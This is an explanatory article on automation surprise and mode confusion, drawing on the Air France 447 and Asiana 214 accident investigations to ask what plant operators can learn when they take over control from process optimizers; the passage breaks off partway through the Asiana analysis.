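# Automation surprise and mode confusion in aviation: which lessons hold for plant operators taking over from optimizers

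## What do takeover, mode and automation surprise mean in a cockpit and in a plant?

An autopilot flies most of an airline flight, and automatic controllers run a refinery, chemical works or power station for most of the year. People supervise by choosing targets, watching the instruments, and stepping in when the automation cannot handle a situation or does something they did not intend. A takeover begins when a person resumes control from automation and lasts while they work out what state the aircraft or plant is in and steady it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have examined cockpit takeovers closely because pilots have crashed aircraft that had little or nothing wrong with them. Plant operators now face a related problem. They may have to take over from an optimizer, software that picks a plant's operating conditions, after it has moved the plant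 to conditions no operator would have chosen by hand.

Research on cockpits and plants has long overlapped. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about process plants but took examples from the flight deck, and her warning that automatic control can hide a growing fault applies to both. She also gave a reason to treat a takeover as a period of time. She observed that operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they were due to take control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from automation in a hurry has no time for this and must act on very little information. Not every takeover follows a failure. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present.

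### The cockpit

Automatic flight relies on several devices. The autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail to hold a heading, an altitude or a rate of climb. The autothrottle sets engine thrust. The flight director only draws bars on the pilot's main display to show which way to steer, and a pilot flying by hand can follow them. The crew enters the route, with its altitudes and speeds, into a computer called the flight management system.

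These devices work in modes, which are settings that determine which variables an automated system controls and how it responds to inputs. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe a range of modes between hand flying and full automation. In the most automated mode, the aircraft follows the whole programmed route, sideways and vertically, with no further input. In less automated modes, the pilot dials a single heading, speed or altitude into a panel, and the aircraft reaches and holds that value.

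The mode also determines how the aircraft holds its speed. In some modes the autothrottle holds it by changing thrust. In others the thrust stays fixed, often at idle during a descent, and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. Crews can tell which method is in use from the flight mode annunciations, short labels on the display that also shows the aircraft's tilt relative to the horizon.

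A few terms from aerodynamics come up in almost every accident of this kind. The angle of attack is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the wing. It differs from the angle of the nose above the horizon, because an aircraft can point upwards while it falls, and the air then strikes the wing steeply from below. Lift grows with the angle of attack up to a limit. Past that limit, the airflow breaks away from the top of the wing and lift drops. This is a stall, and it can happen while the engines are running normally. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, even though the aircraft is losing height. The flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and attitudes in which a crew can fly the aircraft under control. Slow flight is near the edge of the envelope because a slow wing needs a larger angle of attack to carry the same weight. High cruising altitudes are also near the edge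 because the gap between too slow and too fast narrows in thin air.

### The plant

Plant control comes in layers. The bottom layer, conventional control, consists of single loops. In each loop, a sensor measures one variable, and a controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and moves one valve or drive to reduce the difference. A car's cruise control is one such loop, which measures speed and adjusts the throttle. A large plant has hundreds or thousands of these loops.

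Each loop has its own modes. In a furnace that heats oil by burning gas, for example, the gas-flow loop can be in manual, automatic or cascade. In manual, the operator chooses how far the valve opens, and the valve stays there whatever happens to the flow. In automatic, the operator enters a set point for the flow and the controller moves the valve to hold it. The name can mislead newcomers into thinking the plant runs itself, but a person still chooses the target. In cascade, the set point comes from another controller. When the oil runs cool, for instance, the oil-temperature controller raises the set point for gas flow, and the gas-flow controller opens the valve to meet it.

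Single loops interfere with one another. Sending more oil through the furnace lowers the outlet temperature, and burning more gas to raise it uses up oxygen in the flue. Model predictive control, the layer above, handles this with a model of how each adjustment affects each measurement. At every step the software predicts how the process will behave over some period ahead, calculates a coordinated set of moves that keeps all the variables within their limits, makes the first of those moves, then takes new measurements and repeats the calculation. The moves are usually new set points for the loops below.

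The top layer is set-point optimization. A plant could run at many operating points within the limits, each a particular set of flows, temperatures, pressures, levels and valve positions. An optimizer looks for the one that yields the most product or uses the least energy at current prices. Some optimizers only recommend set points, which the operator accepts or rejects. Others write them straight into the control system.

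A learned optimizer is a controller or set-point optimizer whose behaviour comes from training on data or on a simulator, for example by reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and reward. It can work at any of these levels. At the top it sends targets to the model predictive controller, one level down it replaces that controller and writes the set points of the single loops, and at the bottom it moves the valves itself. The lower the level, the more the plant's moment-to-moment behaviour comes from training rather than from rules an engineer wrote. At any level it may settle on an optimizer-chosen state, an operating point that operators have rarely or never run by hand.

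The shutdown system is separate from all these layers. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit.

Engineers normally configure a loop to keep the last set point it received when an operator switches it from cascade to automatic, so that the plant does not change suddenly. When the optimizer goes off, the plant therefore stays where the optimizer left it instead of returning to a familiar condition, and the operator becomes responsible for it.

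### Mode confusion and automation surprise

Mode confusion is a mismatch between the mode a system is in and the mode its user believes it is in. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives an example from driving. Degani set his cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the rain stopped and the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles, by which time he had forgotten the cruise control. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot, expecting the car to slow down for the turn. Just below 40 the cruise control cut back in, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection, which was empty.

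Andre and Degani went through the states of the cruise control one by one and found that the controls looked the same whether it was only switched on or was holding a stored speed that the driver had overridden. Even a driver who knew the machine perfectly could not have told from the dashboard what would happen when he lifted his foot, so bad memory alone does not explain what happened. The same thing can happen in a control room when someone on the previous shift has left a loop in manual and the screen does not clearly distinguish manual from automatic.

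An indirect mode change is one that the user did not directly command, such as cruise control cutting in without any command at that moment. Pilots described a cockpit example to Sarter and Woods. If a pilot has selected a fixed rate of climb or descent and the airspeed strays out of its target range, the system reverts to a mode that protects the speed. The rate of climb or descent may then change dramatically though nobody has touched anything.

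Automation surprise is a broader term for an event in which automation does something its user did not expect, or fails to do something expected. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) traces it to a gap between what the crew thinks the automation will do and what it is set up to do. The gap may open long before anyone notices it, and crews generally discover it from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. The survey of Dutch airline pilots reported in *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017) includes this late discovery in its definition.

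Surprise can come without mode confusion, as an example from Sarter and Woods's survey of Boeing 737 pilots shows. A crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but air traffic control stopped their climb at 29,000, and they did not correct the cruise altitude in the flight management system. Autopilot, autothrottle and the vertical navigation mode were all on, as the crew believed. But because the system still held the old cruise altitude, the aircraft flew level past the point where it should have started down, which surprised the crew. In Degani's drive, by contrast, mode confusion lasted ten miles before any surprise.

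"Automation surprise" was already commonly used but ill-defined in 1997, according to Andre and Degani. In the same year, Sarter, Woods and Billings published a handbook chapter on the subject, *Automation surprises*. "Mode error", an older term from research on word processors and similar devices, means an action that suits one mode, carried out while the device is in another. For "mode confusion", the oldest use Word Spy found, quoted in its *mode confusion* entry, dates from 1995 and concerns a study of airliner cockpits by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The aviation journalist Learmount, writing about the crash of a China Airlines aircraft at Nagoya, reported that a review team had given mode confusion as its prime example of equipment that makes crew mistakes more likely.

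### Startle and surprise

Automation surprise is an event, whereas surprise on its own is a person's reaction to an event that contradicts what they expected, whether or not the event is sudden. Startle is a fast bodily and emotional reaction to a sudden, intense or threatening event. Lightning that strikes an aircraft with a loud bang startles a crew, even one that has been watching the storm on radar. A fuel reading lower than the crew calculated surprises them without startling them.

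ICAO (2018), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, blurs the distinction between startle and surprise. Its draft circular defines startle as an automatic reflex, with a raised heart rate and blood pressure, set off by a sudden, intense event "that violates a pilot's expectations". That definition would exclude the reaction to an expected thunderclap. Inside Science, reporting on work by the Dutch researcher Annemarie Landman and her colleagues, separates the two more usefully, explaining that turbulence and lightning in a storm can startle without surprising, while an autopilot that suddenly shuts off can do both. Surprise also lasts longer than startle, according to *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise*, and if the person cannot resolve the mismatch between what they expected and what happened, they may become stressed and feel they have lost control.

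To resolve a surprise, people often have to change their frame, the learned mental structure through which they interpret a situation. Psychologists call this reframing. For example, an operator reframes when they first read a falling tank level as a faulty gauge and then realise that the tank is leaking.

### Three ways in which automation stops helping

An autopilot can disconnect, usually with a warning, and leave the crew to fly the aircraft, as happened on Air France 447, an Airbus lost over the Atlantic in 2009. In a plant, the model predictive controller or the optimizer can switch off. An alarm sounds, and the control loops continue at their last set points. The operator knows that a takeover has begun but may not know why, or what condition the plant is in.

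Automation can also stay on and do something unexpected, as when the 737 flew past its descent point or when an optimizer cuts a cooling flow that the operators have always kept high. Before any takeover, the pilot or operator has to decide whether the automation has gone wrong or is doing something sensible for reasons that are hard to see.

The hardest case to notice is when automation stops controlling a variable without any warning. An autothrottle can stay switched on in a mode that no longer moves the thrust levers, so nothing holds the speed. A plant control loop can show "automatic" when its valve is already fully open and cannot supply the extra flow required. The reading may look normal for a while, and an alarm may not sound until the variable has drifted a long way. In the meantime, the pilot or operator does not know that they need to take over.

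Pilots have met all of these, and investigators and experimenters have recorded in detail what the pilots did next. Much less of that evidence concerns the condition of the aircraft when they took over. An autopilot generally flies to heights, headings and speeds that the crew entered, whereas an optimizer chooses the operating point itself. An operator who takes over from an optimizer may therefore have a pilot's difficulties with mode, surprise and time, and also a plant in a condition that they did not choose and may never have run. What can we learn about that operator from the cockpit evidence?

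## What happened on Air France 447 after the autopilot disconnected?

Air France 447, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 31 May 2009 when it crashed in the Atlantic. Searchers raised both flight recorders from the seabed two years later, providing an unusually complete record of the crew's takeover from the autopilot. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructs the flight's last minutes almost second by second.

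### From disconnection to impact

The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 02:02 UTC, as the flight approached a belt of tropical storms, leaving two copilots at the controls. The pilot flying, in the right seat, had 2,936 flying hours, 807 of them on that aircraft type. The monitoring pilot, in the left seat, had more than twice as many total hours and over five times as many on the type.

Forward-facing tubes called pitot probes measure the pressure of the oncoming air, and an airliner's computers calculate airspeed by comparing it with the pressure of the still air outside. The A330 has three probes, each heated. Shortly after 2 h 10 min 03, ice crystals probably collected in the probes faster than the heaters could clear them, and the measured speeds fell sharply. The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60.

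The autopilot disconnected at 2 h 10 min 05, and the flight control computers changed from normal law to alternate law. A control law is the set of rules the computers use to turn the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under normal law the aircraft cannot stall, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law lacks that protection, so the crew has to rely on an audible stall warning. The autothrust disconnected about five seconds after the autopilot.

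The pilot flying said, "I have the controls." The aircraft had started to roll right, by 8 degrees in two seconds, and he moved the stick left and back. He overcorrected in roll, at times moving the stick from one stop to the other, and within about ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees. The stall warning sounded twice, very briefly. At 2 h 10 min 16 the monitoring pilot said they had lost the speeds and began to read out fault messages. He then noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to go down. The pilot flying lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft went on climbing.

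The stall warning sounded again at 2 h 10 min 51, when the angle of attack was about 6 degrees, and continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and pulled the nose up. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall. When the captain came back, at about 2 h 11 min 42, it was descending through 35,000 feet at 10,000 feet per minute, and the angle of attack had passed 40 degrees. None of the three men identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2 h 14 min 28 with its nose still 16 degrees above the horizon.

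### The state the crew inherited

When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was flying almost entirely as the crew had chosen. It was level at 35,000 feet, the altitude in their flight plan, and they had just selected a slightly lower speed, Mach 0.80, because they expected turbulence. The nose had been about 2.5 degrees up. The engines and the instruments that showed pitch and roll were working properly.

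The safety margins were small, though. According to the BEA, an A330 cruising at Mach 0.8 can increase its angle of attack by only about 1.5 degrees before the stall warning sounds, which corresponds to losing about 40 knots. Near the ground, a similar change in angle corresponds to losing only 7 or 8 knots. The recommended maximum altitude that night was about 37,500 feet, so the aircraft had little room to climb.

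Thrust was also too low to hold the aircraft's speed in level flight. To slow the aircraft to Mach 0.80, the autothrust had reduced the engines to 84% N1 (fan speed as a percentage of a reference value), but level flight needed 95%. When the autothrust disconnected, a function called thrust lock kept the engines at 84%, a setting suited only to a few seconds of slowing down. A flashing label and a repeating chime signal thrust lock, but the pilot has to notice them and move the levers. The pilot flying did so after about 13 seconds, so the aircraft lost less speed from the low thrust than from the climb, which had already reached 6,000 feet per minute.

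The climb slowed the aircraft considerably. If thrust and drag cancel out, an aircraft loses speed as it climbs, because the sum of its kinetic and potential energy, ½v² + gh per kilogram, stays the same. In the BEA's worked example, an A330 at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 has a true airspeed of 461 knots, and a climb of 3,000 feet reduces that to about 380. At the lower speed the wing needs a larger angle of attack, which eliminates the 1.5 degrees of margin.

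The crew could have avoided all this without knowing their airspeed. For an aircraft of known weight at a known altitude, a given nose angle and thrust produce a predictable speed. In the emergency drill for unreliable airspeed, which relies on this, the pilots switch off the autopilot, autothrust and flight director, set the thrust by hand to a recommended value and hold the nose at 5 degrees. That keeps the aircraft within its flight envelope while they look up more exact figures in a handbook. Pitot icing normally clears within a minute or two, and on this flight the left-hand airspeed reading was correct again after 29 seconds.

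Even without the drill, the crew had to do very little at first. Under alternate law the computers still held the flight path in pitch when nobody touched the stick, and only the roll needed regular correction by hand. The BEA simulated the first 54 seconds with no input from the pilot flying and found that the aircraft would have rolled gradually, with little change in pitch or altitude. The crew would still have had to restore the thrust, because under this law an aircraft with too little thrust slows down and eventually stalls even if nobody touches the stick.

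### What misled the crew

The false speeds also disturbed the altitude reading. An A330-200 corrects its altitude reading for speed, and when the measured speed fell, the pilot flying's display showed a loss of about 330 feet and a descent of around 600 feet per minute. His first pull on the stick may have been an attempt to regain the cruising level. If so, it was a reasonable response to a false indication, but much too large.

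Once the aircraft had actually left its altitude, an alert chord sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the long stall warning, including 31 seconds without a break. The alert was correct, but the chord did not indicate whether the aircraft was too high or too low, and it filled the cockpit with noise when the crew most needed to hear something else. At 2 h 10 min 47, one of the pilots pressed a lit amber button next to the unlit button that would have silenced the alert. The BEA could not establish whether he was trying to stop the noise or pressed the button because it was lit.

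The fault messages added to the confusion. The computers had rejected the airspeed readings, and the flight control computers have a check designed to detect blocked probes. But the central message screen showed the crew only that the autopilot and autothrust were off and that the flight controls were in alternate law. No message identified the airspeeds as unreliable. One line gave a maximum speed, and none gave a minimum. The monitoring pilot spent much of the first half minute searching these messages for a cause instead of watching the aircraft's pitch.

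Suspecting a fault in his colleague's source of speed data, the pilot not flying then switched the right-hand display to the third source, whose probe was still blocked. The original source was about to recover, so the switch left the pilot flying with a false speed for longer than necessary. At about 2 h 11 min 06 all three displayed speeds agreed at 185 knots, and for roughly half a minute both pilots could see the correct speed during a stall that neither had recognised.

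The flight director misled the crew in a different way. When the airspeed readings fail, the autopilot and autothrust disconnect and stay off until a pilot presses a button, but the flight director stays switched on. Its bars disappear from the display and return automatically about a second after two speed sources agree. On this flight they disappeared and returned several times. Before the disconnection, they had shown the pilot how to hold 35,000 feet. When they reappeared at 2 h 10 min 26, they were in vertical-speed mode with a target climb of 6,000 feet per minute, roughly the climb that the pilot flying had put the aircraft into. From 2 h 10 min 47 until 2 h 11 min 40, through the start of the stall, the target was a climb of 1,400 feet per minute.

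This was an indirect mode change, shown only by a small label on each pilot's display, which neither pilot read out. The pilot flying may have believed that the bars were still guiding him to the cruising level. Because the bars had vanished and come back, they may have seemed more trustworthy, since a pilot could suppose that any bars on display must be valid. The BEA thought it likely that they influenced him. During the stall he kept the aircraft symbol close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it.

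The flight director bars may well have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up later, when he most needed to lower it, but they cannot explain how the climb began. They were missing for most of the first 20 seconds, and when they did appear briefly they were in a mode that leads back to the selected altitude. The recorder stored whether the bars were visible but not where they were, so the investigators had to calculate their positions, with good accuracy for some periods and only an upper limit for others. The evidence is thinner than the headline of AIN's trade press article, *Final AF447 Report Suggests Pilot Slavishly Followed Flight Director Pitch-Up Commands*, suggests.

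The crew had several reasons to doubt the stall warning. Its two early bursts lasted about a second and less than half a second. They should have lasted longer, but the angle at which the warning sounds depends on the measured speed, and the blocked probes had raised that threshold to about 10 degrees. The monitoring pilot asked "What is that?" and mentioned alternate law a few seconds later, but his colleague may never have taken in what it meant. A pilot who believed the aircraft was still in normal law would have concluded that it could not stall and that the warning was false. If so, this was mode confusion about the flight controls as well as the flight director.

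The pilot flying also seems to have feared flying too fast. The message screen showed a maximum speed, the arrow that predicts speed a few seconds ahead briefly indicated an acceleration, and he may have mistaken the shaking caused by the stall for a sign of high speed. Pilots learn in theory courses to treat overspeed as seriously as a stall. During the long stall warning he first set full thrust, which is a response to a stall. Shortly afterwards he said that he had the impression of speed, brought the thrust levers back to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, which are responses to overspeed. He did not keep the nose down either time.

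The stall warning then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, as they were in the deep stall, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and switch the warning off. The sensors need a minimum airflow, and designers wanted to prevent false alarms. When the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning returned, and when he raised it, the warning stopped. At least twice, he responded to the returning warning by pulling back. This reversal probably confused the captain most, since he came in as the warning fell silent and then heard it start and stop repeatedly. The BEA judged that the aircraft was doubtless beyond recovery by then, so the warning's logic better explains why the crew did not understand the fall than why they lost control.

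Meanwhile, the computers were trimming the aircraft nose-up. The horizontal stabilizer, the large surface at the tail, balances the aircraft in pitch, and under alternate law the computers adjust it automatically to match the pilot's stick input. The pilot flying was commanding more lift than the slowing wing could supply, and in about a minute the stabilizer moved from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up, where it stayed until impact. After that, releasing the stick was not enough to bring the nose down, and only a firm, sustained push could have done so.

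The pilot also could not have felt the stall coming through the stick. On older aircraft, a pilot who slows down at a constant height has to pull harder and harder, but an A330 in alternate law needs no extra pull. Another control law, for extreme attitudes, would have stopped the automatic trimming. Because the computers had rejected all the speed data, only extreme readings of attitude or motion could have triggered that law, and the aircraft never reached them. In other accidents, an autopilot has changed the trim before handing over. On Air France 447, the stabilizer moved after the takeover, in response to the pilot's own commands, and the BEA did not include this movement in its summary of causes.

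### Thirteen crews who kept control

The BEA's human-factors team asked whether another crew would have done the same in that situation. It could partly answer this because other A330 and A340 crews had already lost their airspeed readings in cruise. The BEA studied thirteen such events for which it had crew reports and recorded data. They occurred at five airlines, and four were at Air France.

The autopilot disconnected without any action from the crew in all thirteen events. In twelve, the flight controls stayed in alternate law until the end of the flight. The autothrust disconnected in ten, and in five of those the thrust stayed locked for more than a minute. The stall warning sounded in nine, and one event lasted more than three minutes. These pilots faced much the same situation as the crew of Air France 447, in cloud and turbulence and at similar altitudes.

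All thirteen crews stayed inside the flight envelope. The pilots prioritized the flight path and either held a normal cruise attitude or descended to gain some margin. Altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet, apart from five deliberate descents after a stall warning, the largest of which was 3,500 feet.

The thirteen crews succeeded, but the records show no sign that any of them carried out the unreliable-airspeed drill. None appears to have switched off the flight director or set the recommended nose angle. Four crews did not identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and almost all the crews who heard the stall warning found it surprising and irrelevant. It was therefore not unusual that the Air France 447 crew failed to identify the problem, recall the drill or believe the early warnings. The large and persistent pull on the stick set their flight apart from the others.

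These events count against blaming the crash on startle alone. Thirteen other crews had an autopilot disconnect without warning in bad weather, most of them with alarms as well, and none lost control. But the sample is small. If one crew in ten lost control in such an event, thirteen safe outcomes in a row would still occur about a quarter of the time. The sample also favours safe outcomes, because the BEA needed the crews' own reports.

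A fourteenth case shows that the Air France pilots were not alone in their first reaction. In November 2003, at least two probes iced up on an A330 of the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled back when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go, and the nose reached 13 degrees up. The BEA left the flight out of its set because it had no crew report, but cited it as another example of startle. The sequence lasted four minutes, with violent changes in the load on the aircraft. But when the stall warning sounded, this crew pushed the nose down hard, and their altitude changed by less than 600 feet.

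### Startle, training, displays or organization?

Startle explains the first few seconds well. The BEA thought that any crew would have been surprised, and it attributed the size of the pilot's first inputs to startle and emotional shock, made worse by his lack of practice at high altitude. He had also been worrying aloud about the weather and wanted to climb above the cloud. The investigators found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling back on the stick. They suggested that roll, speed or the messages had absorbed his attention, that he was half-consciously carrying out the climb he had wanted, that turbulence had disguised the effect of his inputs, or that he had no mental capacity left. Experiments can test how long startle affects pilots, but neither they nor the recorders can show which of these explanations is right.

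The two copilots' training may not have prepared them for this situation. Both had done an unreliable-airspeed exercise in the simulator a few months earlier, but it included none of the many fault messages that appeared on Flight 447. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and knew how to respond. They had not trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude. The pilot flying set roughly full thrust and a nose-up angle of 12 degrees, which is close to the drill for a stall warning just after take-off. He may have remembered that drill and used it in the wrong situation. Training is a better explanation than startle for why he kept pulling back on the stick. Yet the four other Air France crews presumably had much the same training, and they kept control.

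Team training for the crew matters here too. The captain had not named his deputy in front of both copilots, and the less experienced man was implicitly in charge while his colleague increasingly led. Neither pilot told the other what flight path he was aiming for. The sidesticks made this worse because one pilot cannot easily see the other's inputs. The monitoring pilot asked for a descent but never specified a nose angle or altitude, and when the nose came down a little, he went back to working on the fault.

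The argument about display design has the broadest support, because other crews had the same difficulties with the same equipment. They too got no message about unreliable speed, saw flight director bars return by themselves and heard a stall warning they did not believe. The aircraft did not display the angle of attack, and the stall speed marker disappeared once the computers had rejected the speeds. The BEA questioned whether the bars should return automatically and saw a need for a visual signal to accompany the stall warning. Better displays would probably have shortened the confusion. However, the monitoring pilot still had the pitch, altitude and rate of climb he needed to save the aircraft, displayed among much that he did not need, and he used them to detect the climb within about half a minute.

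Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017), in *Cognition, Technology, and Organizational Limits*, examine how the pilots came to be unprepared. They build on an idea from studies of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, that every organization has limits on what it can do with its present skills, technology and rules, and fails when events push it past them. In their account, cockpit automation is such a limit. It prevents accidents by keeping the aircraft well away from the edge of its flight envelope, but this also deprives pilots of experience near the edge. When the automation disconnects, it can leave them in conditions it had kept them out of, with very little time to learn about them. They also argue that designers cannot foresee every interaction between parts of such a system. The stall warning that went silent when the pilot pulled back fits this argument well.

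Oliver and colleagues support the wider argument with accident statistics. Most kinds of airline accident have become rarer, but loss of control has not, and it accounted for 43% of deaths between 2010 and 2014. Those figures include losses of control from every cause, so they don't show how many began with automation. The theory helps explain why a crew might be vulnerable, but it is weaker at explaining why this crew lost control when the thirteen other crews did not, since they flew the same highly automated types and presumably had little more practice at altitude.

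The BEA's account of how reports of the earlier events were handled gives more specific evidence about the organizations involved. Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that ice crystals could block the probes. They exchanged technical information, tested probes in wind tunnels, replaced some of them and sent memos to pilots. They considered the risk under control because a drill existed and no earlier flight had strayed far from its path. Nobody noticed that crews were repeatedly failing to use the drill, and the safe outcomes hid how weak that defence was. This was a failure by the airline, the manufacturer and the regulators, whatever one concludes about the pilots.

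### The 2026 judgment

French courts have disagreed about whether Air France and Airbus were criminally responsible for the crash. In 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, finding that they had made mistakes but that prosecutors had not proved the mistakes caused the crash. The Paris Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 21 May 2026. It held the companies "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each of them €225,000, the maximum, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. The prosecution's case centred on poor training and a failure to follow up earlier incidents, according to CNA's *Airbus, Air France found guilty of manslaughter over 2009 Atlantic crash* (2026).

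The appeal judges reached their view after rehearing all the evidence, not just reviewing the lower court's application of the law. But a criminal court decides who is at fault, and the BEA's investigations expressly do not. The court and the BEA can therefore agree on the facts even though the court holds the companies solely responsible and the BEA lists the crew's actions among the causes.

The conviction may not be final. Both companies have always denied criminal liability, and on the day of the judgment Airbus said it would appeal to France's highest court, while Air France did not immediately respond, AFP reported. A further appeal would concern points of law, according to Republic World's *Paris Appeals Court Finds Airbus, Air France Guilty of Corporate Manslaughter* (2026), and would not re-examine what happened in the cockpit.

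## Why did the Asiana 214 crew not notice that nothing was holding their airspeed?

On Asiana 214, automatic control of the airspeed stopped 77 seconds before the crash, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit realised it, whereas the pilots of Air France 447 knew at once that their autopilot had disconnected. The Asiana plane, a Boeing 777, was arriving in San Francisco from Seoul on 6 July 2013, in clear weather with the runway in view, when it struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

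The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, reported its findings in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014). Albright's *Case Study* reprints the report's timeline and much of its analysis.

### A high approach

The pilot flying was an experienced Airbus A320 captain who had nearly finished his training on the 777. His instructor, who was supervising a trainee for the first time, was the monitoring pilot in the right-hand seat. A relief first officer watched from the seat behind them. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the pilot flying had to judge the descent by eye and from the distance and altitude on his displays. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the investigators' slides for the board, reports that he had never made a visual approach without that beam in a real aircraft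 and was stressed about it.

Fourteen miles out, the aircraft was only slightly above the ideal 3-degree path. Air traffic control then asked the crew to hold 180 knots until five miles from the runway. The autopilot was in flight level change, a mode that controls speed with the nose, not with thrust. When the pilot selected a lower speed, the autopilot raised the nose to slow down, and the aircraft descended at only about 300 feet per minute. He switched to a mode that holds a set rate of descent but chose 1,000 feet per minute, which was too slow to get back to the path. The instructor remarked that they were high. The pilot increased the rate to 1,500, then returned it to 1,000 less than half a minute later.

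At five miles the crew were still 400 feet too high. Test pilots from Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later started simulator approaches from that point and could not get the aircraft settled by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's descent rate limits.

### How the autothrottle went into HOLD

As is normal, the pilot had set the altitude window to 3,000 feet, the height he would climb to if he had to abandon the landing. At about 1,550 feet, 84 seconds before impact, he selected flight level change, apparently to descend faster. That mode takes the aircraft to the selected altitude, which was far above it, so the thrust levers moved forward and the nose began to rise.

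He responded within about three seconds by disconnecting the autopilot, pulling the levers back to idle and pushing the nose down. Because he had overridden the levers by hand, the autothrottle changed to HOLD, a mode in which it does not move them. This indirect mode change left the levers where he wanted them.

The pilot had not called out his selection, and the instructor was probably busy with the flaps. When the instructor said "speed" a few seconds later, the pilot answered with the target of 137 knots and set it on the panel. Setting the target may have strengthened his impression that the autothrottle would hold that speed.

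The crew missed a last chance to restore speed control when the instructor switched off the pilot's flight director but left his own on. With the autopilot disconnected, having both off even briefly would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode. Asiana's crews had an informal practice of switching both off on a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. Both men later said they had followed this practice, but the Boeing manuals did not mention that it reset the autothrottle, so neither had a reason to check that both had been off.

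### From 500 feet to the seawall

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Airspeed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 500 | 137 | Airspeed passes through the target; engines at idle |
| 30 | 400 | 134 | Instructor says they are on the glidepath |
| 26 | 331 | 130 | Runway lights show the aircraft slightly low |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | Runway lights show it well below the path |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | Low-airspeed alert chimes |
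| 7 | 90 | 110 | Instructor says "speed" and pushes the thrust levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | Lowest speed; nose about 12 degrees up; stall warning has begun |
| 0 | Seawall | 106 | Impact |

At 500 feet the aircraft was at the right speed and close to the right path, but it was only passing through both. Flight Safety Foundation called these indications deceptive. The aircraft had lost 14 knots in the previous 20 seconds and was descending at 1,200 feet per minute, when about 700 would have kept it on the path. Its engines were at 24% N1 instead of about 56%. Asiana's rules required the crew to abandon such an unstable approach, but according to industry figures cited by the NTSB, pilots continue about 97% of them.

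The pilot reacted to the low flight path before anyone reacted to the speed. He recalled thinking that if the runway lights showed four reds, he would fail his flight and be embarrassed. He raised the nose, which slowed the descent but also reduced airspeed because the engines were still at idle. Sixteen seconds before impact the instructor said "it's low" and the pilot agreed, but neither touched the thrust levers.

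The instructor remembered seeing 120 knots at about 200 feet and wondering whether the autothrottle was not working. From 200 feet, he took about 11 seconds to push the thrust levers forward, a delay the NTSB attributed to surprise, nonstandard communication and confusion over roles. The NTSB calculated that the crew probably had to begin a climb at least 11 seconds before impact to clear the ground. The low-airspeed alert sounded at that moment. The instructor moved the levers about four seconds later, and the engines had reached 92% N1 by the time the aircraft hit the wall.

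### What HOLD is for

Boeing created HOLD to give pilots more control. Cox, the NTSB's investigator for flight operations on this accident, explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* that on older models, pilots had to disconnect the autothrottle to adjust the thrust briefly. On the 777, the autothrottle detects that the pilot has moved the levers and stops driving them. Cox stresses that the automation worked as Boeing had designed it.

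The logic suits a long descent from cruising altitude. The selected altitude is below the aircraft, the thrust goes to idle, and the autopilot holds the speed by raising or lowering the nose. The autothrottle is not needed, so it changes to HOLD, and the pilot can add a little power by hand without working against its motor. HOLD ends automatically when the aircraft reaches the selected altitude. Asiana 214 was flying safely this way six minutes before the crash, at about 6,300 feet and 211 knots. When the pilot changed to the fixed descent rate, the autothrottle automatically went back to controlling speed.

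HOLD is therefore safe only if something else is controlling the speed and the mode will end in time. Neither was true on the final approach. The autopilot was off, and the selected altitude was above the descending aircraft, so the aircraft would not reach it and end the mode. The instructor's flight director still showed the pitch needed to hold 137 knots, but the pilot flying had no flight director bars on his own display. Following them would not have brought the aircraft to the runway, because at idle thrust it could keep its speed only by descending more steeply than the glidepath.

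### A belief that was usually true

The pilot told investigators that the autothrottle always maintained the selected speed while it was on, and that it would take over again when he let go of the levers. He thought selecting flight level change made no difference, because he was flying by hand and the autothrottle was always working. He also expected it to apply full power at a minimum speed, as he believed a similar protection did on the A320.

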